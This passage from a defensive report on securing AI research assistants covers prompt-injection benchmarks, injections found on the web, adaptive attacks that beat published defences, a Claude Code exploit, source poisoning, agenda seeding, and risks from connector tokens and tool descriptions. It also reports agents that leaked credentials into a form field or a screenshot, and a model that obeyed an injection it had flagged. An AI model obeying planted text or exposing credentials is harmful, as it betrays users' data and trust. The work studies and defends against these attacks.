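| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

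The fourth column can't be used to rank the models, because OpenAI's percentage is an average over single attempts, while Gray Swan's is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks works. The difference is large when an attacker can keep trying. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, succeeded at least once 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

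An assistant's resistance to these attacks depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, it failed most of the time if attackers had enough attempts. A fund choosing an assistant therefore needs the attack success rate for reading email and documents, and the rate for coding is a poor substitute.

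Rates measured on the same test are clearly falling. On Gray Swan's general test, the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Gray Swan's tracker also found that models whose weights anyone can download are generally more vulnerable than closed ones, which matters to a supplier that hosts such a model to keep costs down. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Gray Swan says it funds its own public assessments and controls the conclusions. Gray Swan also develops tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's Nemotron came last, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favour.

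Research assistants may be harder to hijack than these tests suggest, at least with crude attacks. Luo and colleagues compared several ways of getting an attacker's choice recommended first, across 3,520 sandboxed research runs, and found plain prompt injection nearly ineffective. But the security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. It also calls its benchmark the only known one to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% figure.

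### Instructions on the live web

Three analyses from 2026 looked for injections on public websites. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases. They checked the matches partly by hand and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding two other sources brought the total to 15,387.

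Only 13 of the 15,387 injections are requests for secrets. The largest group, with 8,894, is meant to make the assistant produce garbage. Another 4,093 are instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 are meant to unmask automated visitors. Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, apparently to fend off programs that harvest their pages. For the pension fund, the 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputations are more worrying, since they include demands to promote a product, cite a page as authoritative or write only positive reviews.

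Google ran a similar search in April 2026, using phrase matching, then its Gemini model to classify the candidates, then human review. It also found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one page that traps them with text that never stops loading. The few attempts at theft or destruction were unsophisticated. Google reported 32% more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, but didn't give the counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

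Sewani sees a more serious threat in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a post for the security company Forcepoint. The ten injections include an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, a request for a secret access key, and a command to delete files. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using injection as a weapon, and that templates shared between sites suggest organised tools. The sample doesn't quite support this. One injection is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to repeat the word "cows". A third is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover for an attack, though it seems more likely to be a joke. Sewani doesn't identify a victim of any of the ten.

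All three searches would miss instructions in unusual wording, and Khodayari and colleagues point out that a site could show its injection only to AI agents. More importantly for the fund, the searches cover only the public web, and an attacker targeting a particular analyst would use private email or shared documents.

### Defences inside the model

Developers have four main ways of making a model less likely to obey text it should only read.

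The simplest defence is to mark external text. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described a version called spotlighting. The orchestrator puts delimiters around a web page, inserts a special character between all its words, or encodes the whole passage, and the standing instructions tell the model never to obey text marked this way. In their experiments, this reduced the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. Spotlighting requires no training, but it relies on the model to respect the marks, and Ye and colleagues' experiments with role markers give some reason to doubt that it will.

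A second defence is to train the model to follow a priority order, such as the harmony format's ranking of roles. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes how to produce the training data. Developers generate conversations in which lower-ranked text, such as a search result, contradicts higher-ranked instructions. They then train the model to respond as if the contradictory text were absent.

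StruQ and SecAlign, two methods by Chen and colleagues, go further and train the model to ignore all instructions in data. The orchestrator uses reserved markers to put the request and the data into separate fields. StruQ trains on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one to the user and one to the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first. The separation resembles a parameterised query, but only the model's training enforces it. However, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left assistants easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times.

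The fourth defence is a detector, usually a smaller model that examines incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Detectors raise false alarms because security experts quote the phrases attackers use. Khodayari and colleagues found that slightly over half of their 31,206 phrase matches were innocent, such as tutorials and news articles. A phrase-matching detector at the pension fund might block a warning from the fund's own security team. Missing a real injection is a worse error, and an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly to avoid detection, which is why David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases.

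A model can also follow an instruction that it has identified as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues found this in six of their runs, and in some of them the model warned the user about the page while following the instruction.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the low attack success rates in papers on these defences came from fixed attacks that were not designed to beat the defence being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules), adapting their attacks to each one. The defences included marking, training and detectors.

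Their automated attacks all use the same loop. A program proposes several versions of an attack, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best to produce the next batch. Some attacks use the model's internal gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output. Others use reinforcement learning or a language model that rewrites promising attempts. The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 human participants and a $20,000 prize fund.

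The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Against spotlighting on AgentDojo, the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human participants beat every defence they faced. These attackers had more attempts and better feedback than a promoter with a web page would normally get, so the percentages don't predict everyday losses. But a near-zero success rate against fixed attacks is almost no evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

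A case from August 2026 suggests that the lesson still holds for newer products. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has an automatic mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with a safety check. Heaton (2026) recounts in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that an outside firm ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

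Rehberger's attack contained no harmful order, so a detector that searches for instructions would have found nothing. He set up a website that rejected the assistant's normal page request, so the assistant tried a command-line tool and received a compressed archive. It declined to run the unknown program inside and wrote its own script to read the files. But it ran the script in the unpacked folder, where Rehberger had put a file with the same name as a standard software component, and the script loaded his file instead.

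### Is a lower rate worth having?

David C sees marking, training and detection as attempts to make up for the lack of a parameterised query. He notes that engineers fixed other confusions of data and instructions by enforcing a separation between the two. For example, some Arm processors tag regions of memory with their purpose. He accepts that the defences inside the model make attacks harder, but warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop them.

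He also warns of a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after developers had spent years building databases into websites without protection. It became rare only once safer defaults spread. Companies are now building language models into most of their software just as quickly, but no safe default is available.

Developers mostly concede that prompt injection may never be fully solved. OpenAI acknowledged this in December 2025, according to The Decoder, and Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that it isn't a problem one solves and then leaves behind. Developers argue that fewer successful attacks still mean less harm. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the company's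 older safeguards, and 1.4% with its improved ones.

Willison finds such numbers unconvincing. He argues that a security filter that catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs to succeed only once.

Which of them is right depends on the attacker. People who plant injections on public websites mostly reuse a few templates and don't know who will read them. Against them, a model that obeys one time in fifty prevents most of the harm. By contrast, a fund manager who wants rivals' quotes could subscribe to the pension fund's assistant, if it is a commercial product, test wordings in private until one works reliably, and then share a single PDF. The fund would see one attempt, and the published rate would be little guide to whether it succeeds.

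A low attack success rate is a good reason for the fund to prefer one model over another, but it should choose the assistant's permissions as if every attack would succeed. A flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, let hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without any action by the user.

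## How can sources mislead a report without giving orders?

An assistant that ignored every planted instruction could still write a false report, because it has to rely on some of what it reads. Source poisoning means planting misleading material in sources to change a report without giving the assistant any instruction. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, recount a Chinese case from March 2026 in which a television investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices.

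A fake review contains only claims about a product, as a genuine one does, so an instruction detector has nothing to find. Training a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help either, because the assistant still needs the data to answer the question. Planted material doesn't have to be false to mislead. *Lazy Grounding* (Luo et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which true but distracting evidence lowered the accuracy of search assistants by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

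### A planted claim, stage by stage

Suppose a promoter wants an expensive infrastructure fund to do well in the analyst's fee comparison. The promoter invents a "fee stability score" and publishes a guide to infrastructure funds. The guide is mostly accurate, but adds that experienced investors check this score. Two pages on other sites report that the promoter's fund has the best score.

At retrieval, the analyst's question brings up the guide along with genuine pages. At planning, the model has no fee stability scores, so it searches for them and finds them only on the promoter's pages. When the model weighs the evidence, those pages agree with each other and nothing contradicts them, because no other source mentions the score. The finished note ranks the fund higher and cites the promoter's pages, with working links and pages that support the sentences citing them.

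Luo and colleagues call this last step citation laundering. A poisoned source gains credibility from the genuine ones cited around it, and a reader is unlikely to check any one citation among dozens.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

An attacker can also add content to a page that assistants already retrieve, instead of trying to get a new page noticed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research assistants. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the assistants retrieved were on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, where users supply the content. The assistants repeatedly retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions. One assistant, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

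An attacker can therefore search for a topic, note which editable pages keep appearing, and add a comment to one of them. Zhang and colleagues call this attack WARP. They simulated it without altering the live web, by intercepting the search results and adding about 13 words to the extract shown for one page. The added words praised an invented product, service or business.

| Assistant | Edited page returned | Report cites the page | Report names the invented entity | Names it, counting only runs that returned the page |
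|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, agents retrieved the text in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports. But the second range matches the last column of the table, which excludes runs where the search engine didn't return the page. Over all runs, 34% to 61% of reports cited the edited page, and 22% to 37% named the invented entity. These rates are still high for one comment, although the assistants used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model.

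Longer pages did not fully protect the assistants from planted text. When they received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end, those words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text. The assistants still named the invented entity in 30% to 53% of the runs that returned an edited thread.

Zhang and colleagues did not run the attack on commercial products, because that would have meant posting false recommendations in public. They could only count how often the products cited user-written pages. Gemini Deep Research did so in 12.1% of cases, and OpenAI Deep Research in 3 of 748. An attacker could therefore reach Gemini Deep Research through such pages. OpenAI's low count is harder to interpret, because a product may read pages that it doesn't cite.

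The topic also matters. When the assistants retrieved the edited page, they named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown coins. After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that people were already trying the attack there.

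### Changing what the assistant compares

The invented fee score is an example of an attack that Luo and colleagues call agenda seeding. The attacker proposes a new standard for comparing products without claiming that the favoured product is the best overall.

To test it, Luo and colleagues ran an assistant 3,520 times in a sandbox, a closed collection of web pages about 20 kinds of consumer product. They invented five products of each kind and scored them on four ordinary criteria. The correct recommendation was the product that led on three of the four, and the attacker's target ranked third. The assistant, which ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or Kimi-K3, searched in three rounds, choosing new queries after each, and then named a top pick. With no attack, it chose the correct product every time.

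Each attack used three new pages on three sites. The first baseline was generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing pages so that AI systems will retrieve them and recommend what they describe. These pages called the target the best overall, in an authoritative tone and with statistics and expert quotations. The second baseline added to each page an instruction addressed to AI assistants. For agenda seeding, one page was a buying guide that never mentioned the target. The guide agreed with mainstream opinion but introduced an invented measure, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations. The other two pages reported that the target led on that measure.

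Agenda seeding made the target the top pick in 16% of runs when there were 18 genuine pages per kind of product, and in 28% when there were only six. The corresponding rates were 0% and 6% for GEO alone, and 5% and 1% for GEO with instructions. The assistant read the GEO pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but the genuine reviews outnumbered and contradicted them. No genuine page contradicted the invented measure used in agenda seeding.

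When there were few genuine pages, agenda seeding succeeded in 47.5% of runs with Qwen, 30% with Kimi and 7.5% with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's reports all mentioned the invented measure but seldom based the ranking on it.

Luo and colleagues then tried four defences on Qwen and DeepSeek:

| Defence | What it does | Target chosen under agenda seeding | Correct product chosen with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
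| None | | 20.0% | 100% |
| Injection detection | Discards pages that try to command an AI | 20.0% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | Drops follow-up queries too far in meaning from the original question | 20.0% | 100% |
| Verification prompt | Tells the assistant to cross-check and to distrust measures that few sources report | 8.8% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | Marks pages found by searching for a concept that only one site had mentioned | 15.0% | 100% |

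The detector stopped the pages with instructions but flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, and it raised token use by about 69%. Query anchoring reduced searches for the invented measure, but many still passed because they were close in meaning to the original question. The assistant also often found the attacker's results in its first round, before writing any follow-up queries.

The verification prompt worked mainly by making the assistant less likely to recommend any product. Under attack, the assistant recommended the target product less often, but it also recommended the correct product less often, in 66.2% of runs instead of 73.1%. An analyst may well prefer a note with no recommendation to a wrong one, but not if the assistant often fails to make a recommendation when there is no attack.

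Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging to address the circular reasoning in the attack. If one site introduces a concept and the assistant searches for it, every page it finds will mention the concept, so those pages can't independently confirm that it matters. The orchestrator tags such pages, and the assistant must not let them decide its conclusion. But tagging took effect in only 21.2% of attacked runs. An attacker can also avoid it by mentioning the concept on two sites. Luo and colleagues tested this without adding pages, by replacing one of the attack's three pages with a second guide. Tagging then lowered the attack's success rate only from 18.8% to 17.5%.

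These figures show that the attack is feasible, but they don't predict how often it would work on a real product. There were few genuine pages, a single model wrote them all, and a simple keyword method ranked them. Luo and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning mode. Bi and colleagues found that, with an ordinary prompt, reasoning lowered the rate at which Kimi-K3 recommended a fake brand from 47.8% to 38.1%, and the rate for another Qwen model from 50.3% to 34.2%.

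### When cross-checking helps

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, tested the simplest case, one unreliable page among real search results. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and prompt injection. Attack success rates ranged from 4.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could choose its own searches, to 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in a basic design that searches once, using the user's exact words. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. They also kept only cases that had already fooled a small model, so the rates measure how often pages that fool one model also fool others.

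GPT-4.1-mini's results show that models can respond very differently to orders and to claims. Its failure rate on prompt injection fell from 88.9% in the basic design to 9.4% in a deep-research design, which splits up the question and searches repeatedly, but its failure rate on misinformation fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%.

More searching did help. When Dong and colleagues made GPT-4.1-mini use all its permitted searches, the overall rate fell from 49.9% with three searches to 36.7% with nine. The bad page appeared only in the first set of results, so each further search added pages the attacker had not written.

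Agreement between pages is much stronger evidence when the pages are independent. Suppose each page has a one in ten chance of giving a particular false fee. If three pages are independent, the chance that all three give it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three copy the same press release, the chance is still one in ten. An assistant that only counts pages can't tell these cases apart.

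Bi and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker fakes agreement between sources. They invented 154 brands and mixed 770 fake pages, five per brand, into a collection of 72,039 real ones. In the simplest version, the pages only asserted that the brand was good. In the next, the same claim appeared in a plausible guide or review. In the most elaborate, ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback on different kinds of page appeared to confirm it. Early drafts that packed in words such as "official" and "certified" led the models to treat the pages as suspect. Bi and colleagues therefore spread the support across several pages, so that some would remain even if an assistant rejected one source.

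The researchers tested ten models on 120 questions, with and without a prompt urging caution. The assistant looked for and read independent evidence about the brand in about 2% of runs without the cautious prompt and 17% with it. It did so about equally often for all three versions of the fake pages, but the share of reports that recommended the brand, even weakly, rose from 28.6% for bare assertions to 38.6% for the most elaborate pages. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. The increase is an average across models, and a few did no worse on the elaborate pages.

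Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads an assistant to correct itself, but the larger problem seems to be that assistants rarely check a claim once they have accepted it. Under the study's cautious prompt, assistants that had accepted a fake brand and then found independent evidence about it dropped the brand in 17 of 23 cases, though this sample is tiny.

*EcoGEO* (2026) describes a similar attack built around the way assistants browse. An entry page written like a buying guide leads to supporting pages, which refer to one another and give the same name, features and even limitations for the product. An assistant that checks sources for contradictions would count this consistency in the product's favour.

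### What the fund can do

The pension fund's operator can have the orchestrator record the page each claim came from, the query that found the page, and the source that first introduced the idea behind the query. For the fee stability score, the record would lead back to the promoter's guide. But it would contain web addresses without the names of the people behind them, so it wouldn't reveal that one promoter runs all three sites. Luo and colleagues suggest also looking at links between publishers, the history of each page and the date on which a claim first appeared. An analyst might then notice that every page about the score dates from the same week, unless the promoter had spaced them out.

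The operator can also separate primary sources, such as regulatory filings and audited accounts, from pages that anyone can edit, and require at least one primary source for any figure that affects a ranking. Zhang and colleagues went further and blocked user-written sites altogether. This removed about two of the 12.5 pages that Co-STORM retrieved per question, and a model's average score for report quality fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that this score misses the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible for restaurants, but such experience matters less for comparing fees. Blocking these sites would not stop the promoter, who publishes on ordinary websites. Primary sources can also be biased. A manager's fee schedule is good evidence of what the manager charges, but not that the charges are low.

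*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes a less drastic approach, in which a model marks each search result as normal evidence, as a fallback for when cleaner sources are lacking, or as something to remove. This depends on the model recognising manipulation. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, a filter using GPT-4.1-mini caught only 44.2% of the unreliable pages, even though the pages' writers had not tried to disguise them. The filter still worked better than reminding the assistant in its instructions that some websites are unreliable, which had little effect.

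The analyst can also check the few citations that the decision depends on, by tracing each figure to its source document and asking who else uses the measure behind a ranking. Automatic citation checkers can't replace this, because they test whether a source supports a sentence, not whether the source is right. Even a careful reader can be deceived if a website shows one version of a page to AI systems and another to people. Luo and colleagues suggest fetching cited pages again from an independent location and comparing the two versions. Citation checks can't detect omissions, such as the cheaper fund that the assistant left out of the note.

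## What risks do data connectors add?

Attackers can send poisoned documents through a connector. The connector itself also adds risk because it holds a credential for private data, often runs on a third party's server, and supplies text that the model reads before starting work.

### From the consent screen to the access token

Most connectors get permission through OAuth, an open standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without knowing the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on it. When the analyst connects the document store, the process runs as follows:

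1. The client, which is the orchestrator's side of the connector, sends a request without a token. The connector's server refuses it and replies with the scopes it requires and directions to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client opens the authorization server's consent screen in the analyst's browser.
3. The analyst approves, and the browser carries a short code back to the client.
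4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret whose fingerprint it sent at the start, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, in a header and never in the web address.

The analyst sees only the consent screen. It usually describes the scopes in a few words, such as "view your files", and leaves out the tools, their descriptions and the companies behind the server.

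Clients should request only the scopes they need, but they rely on the server to specify which those are. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Scopes also tend to accumulate, because when a later task needs more access, the client requests a new token that covers both the old and new scopes. If the analyst once lets the connector share a file, the connector may keep that permission long after the task is finished.

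A "read mail" scope sounds narrow but normally covers the whole mailbox, although the fee comparison needs only one message. NIST's *Back to the Future* mentions Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows finer permissions. Read-only access also carries risks. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* warns that a connector for reading email may download attachments, which can contain malware.

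### Where the token ends up

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. According to NIST, people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* reports that in August 2025 attackers stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, an AI sales assistant connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Requests made with a stolen token would have looked to Salesforce much like Drift's own.

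An authorization server can reduce the damage from a stolen token by issuing tokens that expire quickly. It can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that a copy is useless without the key.

The orchestrator should also keep access tokens out of the model's input. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* describes tests by Okta, which sells identity software, on agents that could read their own credentials. The testers asked one agent to fill in a form for an invented business. It entered every credential it had, including passwords and a GitHub access token, into a visible field, although nobody had asked for them. Another agent refused to give the testers a token in a chat, but they got it to post a screenshot that showed the token.

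A connector can also prompt the user for a secret directly. The Model Context Protocol lets a server request information from the user during a task, and a malicious server could use this to request a password. Under the protocol, servers should not request sensitive information this way, but the user may not know that.

### Whose permissions apply

A connector can act with the user's rights, which limits it to files the user can open, or through a service account, which belongs to a piece of software. A connector using a service account can open everything that account can, whoever is asking. Administrators find service accounts convenient because they set up access once for everybody. But an account that serves investment analysts, lawyers and payroll staff needs access to all their files, so a trainee's question could bring back the directors' salaries. An attacker who hijacks one session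 could reach any of those files too.

When an assistant acts with the analyst's rights, the records may show only the analyst's name. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person it works for. The document store could then allow a request only if both the analyst and the assistant have permission, and record both names.

Permissions can also get lost in a search index. To make documents searchable by meaning, software splits them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It often reads the documents through a service account so that it can index all of them. A search converts the query into numbers too and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. This comparison doesn't check permissions, so unless the index also records who may read each document, the analyst can receive a paragraph from a board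 paper that they aren't allowed to open in the document store.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advise companies to search only the data the user has permission to see and to filter the results before they reach the model, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). Telling the model to withhold restricted passages is a poor substitute, because the model has already received them.

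Applying permissions during the search is better than applying them afterwards. Suppose the index returns the ten closest passages and the analyst may read only two of them. If the software filters afterwards, the model receives only those two, while a search limited to permitted documents could still find ten. The index also has to keep up with permission changes. If the fund removes the analyst from a project on Monday and the index updates its permissions every Sunday, the analyst can search that project's files for another six days.

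### Why a server must refuse other servers' tokens

Suppose the fund adds a currency converter from a small supplier, and one authorization server issues tokens for both the converter and the document store. The supplier receives a token with every request to the converter. If the document store checked only that a token was genuine, the supplier could present that token to the document store and read files as the analyst.

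The Model Context Protocol prevents this by tying each token to one server, called its audience. The client has to name that server when it requests the token, and the server has to reject any token issued for a different server. WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, says that clients have had to name the server since June 2025, but that both steps are "still widely omitted".

A connector's server must not forward the client's token to another service, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). If the document connector calls a storage company's systems, it needs a separate token from that company's authorization server. Otherwise the storage company would have to accept tokens issued for another service, which would defeat the audience check.

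Some connectors are also open to a form of the confused deputy attack because they use the same identity at another company's service for every program that calls them. Once the analyst has approved that identity, the service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can then register a program with the connector, trick the analyst into clicking a link, and collect the authorization code that the service issues. To prevent this, the connector has to ask for the analyst's consent for each new program.

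With so many authorization servers involved, a malicious one could try to get a client to send it a code or token from a legitimate one. Under the July 2026 rules, a client must compare the issuer named in a reply with the one it expected, and reject the reply if they differ. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a client also must not reuse its credentials with a different authorization server. But authorization servers don't yet have to include the issuer in their replies, so a client may have nothing to compare.

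Authorization is optional in the protocol, and these rules apply only to connectors reached over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use to load pages. A connector that runs as a program on the analyst's computer takes its credentials from that computer instead. The rules also don't stop indirect prompt injection, because the requests it causes carry valid tokens.

### NIST's work on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper on how organisations should identify agents and control their access. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how an agent can prove its authority, how a person can delegate authority to it, and how logs can link its actions to a human's approval.

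Some of their questions have no easy answer, such as how to give an agent least privilege when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, and how to decide whether a user may see an answer that combines several sources. At the pension fund, the analyst's whole team might have access to a list of managers, a set of meeting dates and a draft budget, but together these could reveal which manager the fund plans to dismiss.

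Booth and colleagues proposed building on existing standards, including OAuth and the Model Context Protocol, and starting with agents inside organisations. They excluded retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages for a model to use in its answer. Their proposal therefore doesn't cover a simple document-search assistant, although one can still have the problem with shared indexes.

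The paper received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST drew on them in August for *Back to the Future*, which argues that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as shared passwords, long-lived tokens and overly broad access. It also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start accepting them without reading them. On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions.

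NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles. It offers a summary of the responses on the project's page and invites further comments there. The page is now called NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, because US agencies have had to write "Super Intelligence" for AI since September 2026. NIST plans to finish the project with a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratories. Until then, the fund can compare products with the principles, but it has no tested NIST design to copy.

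### Tool descriptions as instructions

The model chooses tools largely by their descriptions, which the connector's server supplies and the orchestrator adds to the model's input with the list of tools. Whoever writes a description can therefore influence the model in any session that includes the connector.

The supplier of the currency converter could abuse this by writing a tool description that instructs the model to look up recent fee quotes in the mailbox before every conversion and put them in a field labelled "context". The analyst would see a correct conversion, and the supplier would receive the quotes. The supplier would not need access to the mailbox, because the assistant would fetch the quotes using the mail connector's token.

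A poisoned web page works only if the assistant opens it, but a poisoned description of a currency converter can affect a session even if the analyst never asks for a conversion, because the description is in the model's context anyway. The converter's input fields determine how much private text it can receive. If it accepts only an amount and two currency codes, it can receive very little, but a free-text field can take a whole email.

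Connectors can also give the assistant general instructions. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that ChatGPT added a field for these, and that the number of connectors using it rose from none in early May 2026 to 283 by the end of June. Most use it to help the model work with their tools. A connector called Aleph instructs the assistant to send feedback whenever a tool gives a wrong or incomplete result. This is probably meant to improve the product, but the feedback could include confidential material the user was working on.

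### Changes after approval

A connector's tools and their descriptions can change after a fund has reviewed and approved them. PromptArmor, which sells connector monitoring, tracked the connectors available in Claude and ChatGPT for six weeks and found changes in 931 of 2,517 (37%). Existing connectors gained 1,686 tools, and their publishers rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Twenty-one previously read-only connectors gained tools that create, edit or delete data.

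Dropbox's connector changed in several ways at once:

| Dropbox connector | First day | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that can write | 3 | 10 |
| Tools marked as destructive | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Adds instructions to the model's input | No | Yes |

An administrator who approved it on the first day would have reviewed a third of the tools it offered six weeks later.

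The overall figures are less certain. PromptArmor doesn't explain how it collected them. It says the 2,517 connectors it tracked were already live in mid-May, but its charts show only 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. Many of the connectors must have joined during the study and had less time to change. If all 931 that changed had been among the original 1,442, the share would be 65%, so 37% may understate how often an established connector changes.

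PromptArmor's figure of one change every nine minutes is also hard to reproduce. At that rate, six weeks (60,480 minutes) would produce about 6,700 changes, but the categories PromptArmor lists add up to 3,937. It may have counted other kinds of change as well. The changes are also spread unevenly across vendors, with just 18 vendors accounting for 1,898 changes.

This kind of monitoring can show that a connector's published tools, descriptions or scopes have changed, but not whether a change is harmful. Most changes are probably ordinary product development, and PromptArmor doesn't report that any of them was an attack. Users may not have granted a newly listed scope. The monitoring also misses changes to the program behind a tool if the publisher leaves the description the same.

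### A second AI service behind the connector

A connector may pass data to another AI model that the fund has never reviewed. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* covers all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory. PromptArmor judged that 386 of their 7,517 tools, or about 5%, were highly likely to call a second AI service, and 189 connectors contained at least one of these tools.

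PromptArmor assessed how likely each tool was to do this, but doesn't report observing any data being sent to another service, so its report's title is more definite than its evidence. Some cases are fairly clear, though. For example, the document-storage company Box offers tools that use its own AI to read a file and answer questions about it. Other cases are harder for a user to notice, such as search by meaning, which also needs a model.

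The second service may store the pension fund's confidential memos in another country, keep them for longer than the fund's contract allows, or use them for training. The connector's publisher can also switch to a different model without telling anyone. PromptArmor gives the example of Zoom, whose search tool may send a query to any of twelve subprocessors (companies that handle data on a supplier's behalf).

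### Reviewing one connector

The fund could review its document connector in six steps:

1. Identify the publisher. The reviewer checks that the company behind the document store also publishes the connector and runs its server. An unofficial connector adds another party that can see the files. Standards for software supply chains can help the reviewer check the code.
2. Limit the scopes. The fee comparison requires read access to the infrastructure folder, with no right to share or delete. The reviewer then tries to open an excluded file and to change a permitted one, and both attempts should fail.
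3. Fix the tool list. The reviewer reads every description, input field and general instruction, switches off the tools the analyst doesn't need, and has the orchestrator store a hash of the approved text. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and even a one-letter change produces a different one. The orchestrator calculates it again whenever it loads the list.
4. List the subprocessors. The supplier states which companies receive file contents or queries, which AI models they use, where they store the data and for how long. The fund adds a duty to announce changes to the contract.
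5. Test revocation. The reviewer cancels the connector's access at the authorization server and tries the old token. The reviewer also tries the refresh token, which a client can exchange for new access tokens. Removing the connector from the assistant's menu may leave both working.
6. Review it again when something changes. If the hash, the scopes, the server's address or the subprocessors change, the connector stays off until someone has approved the difference.

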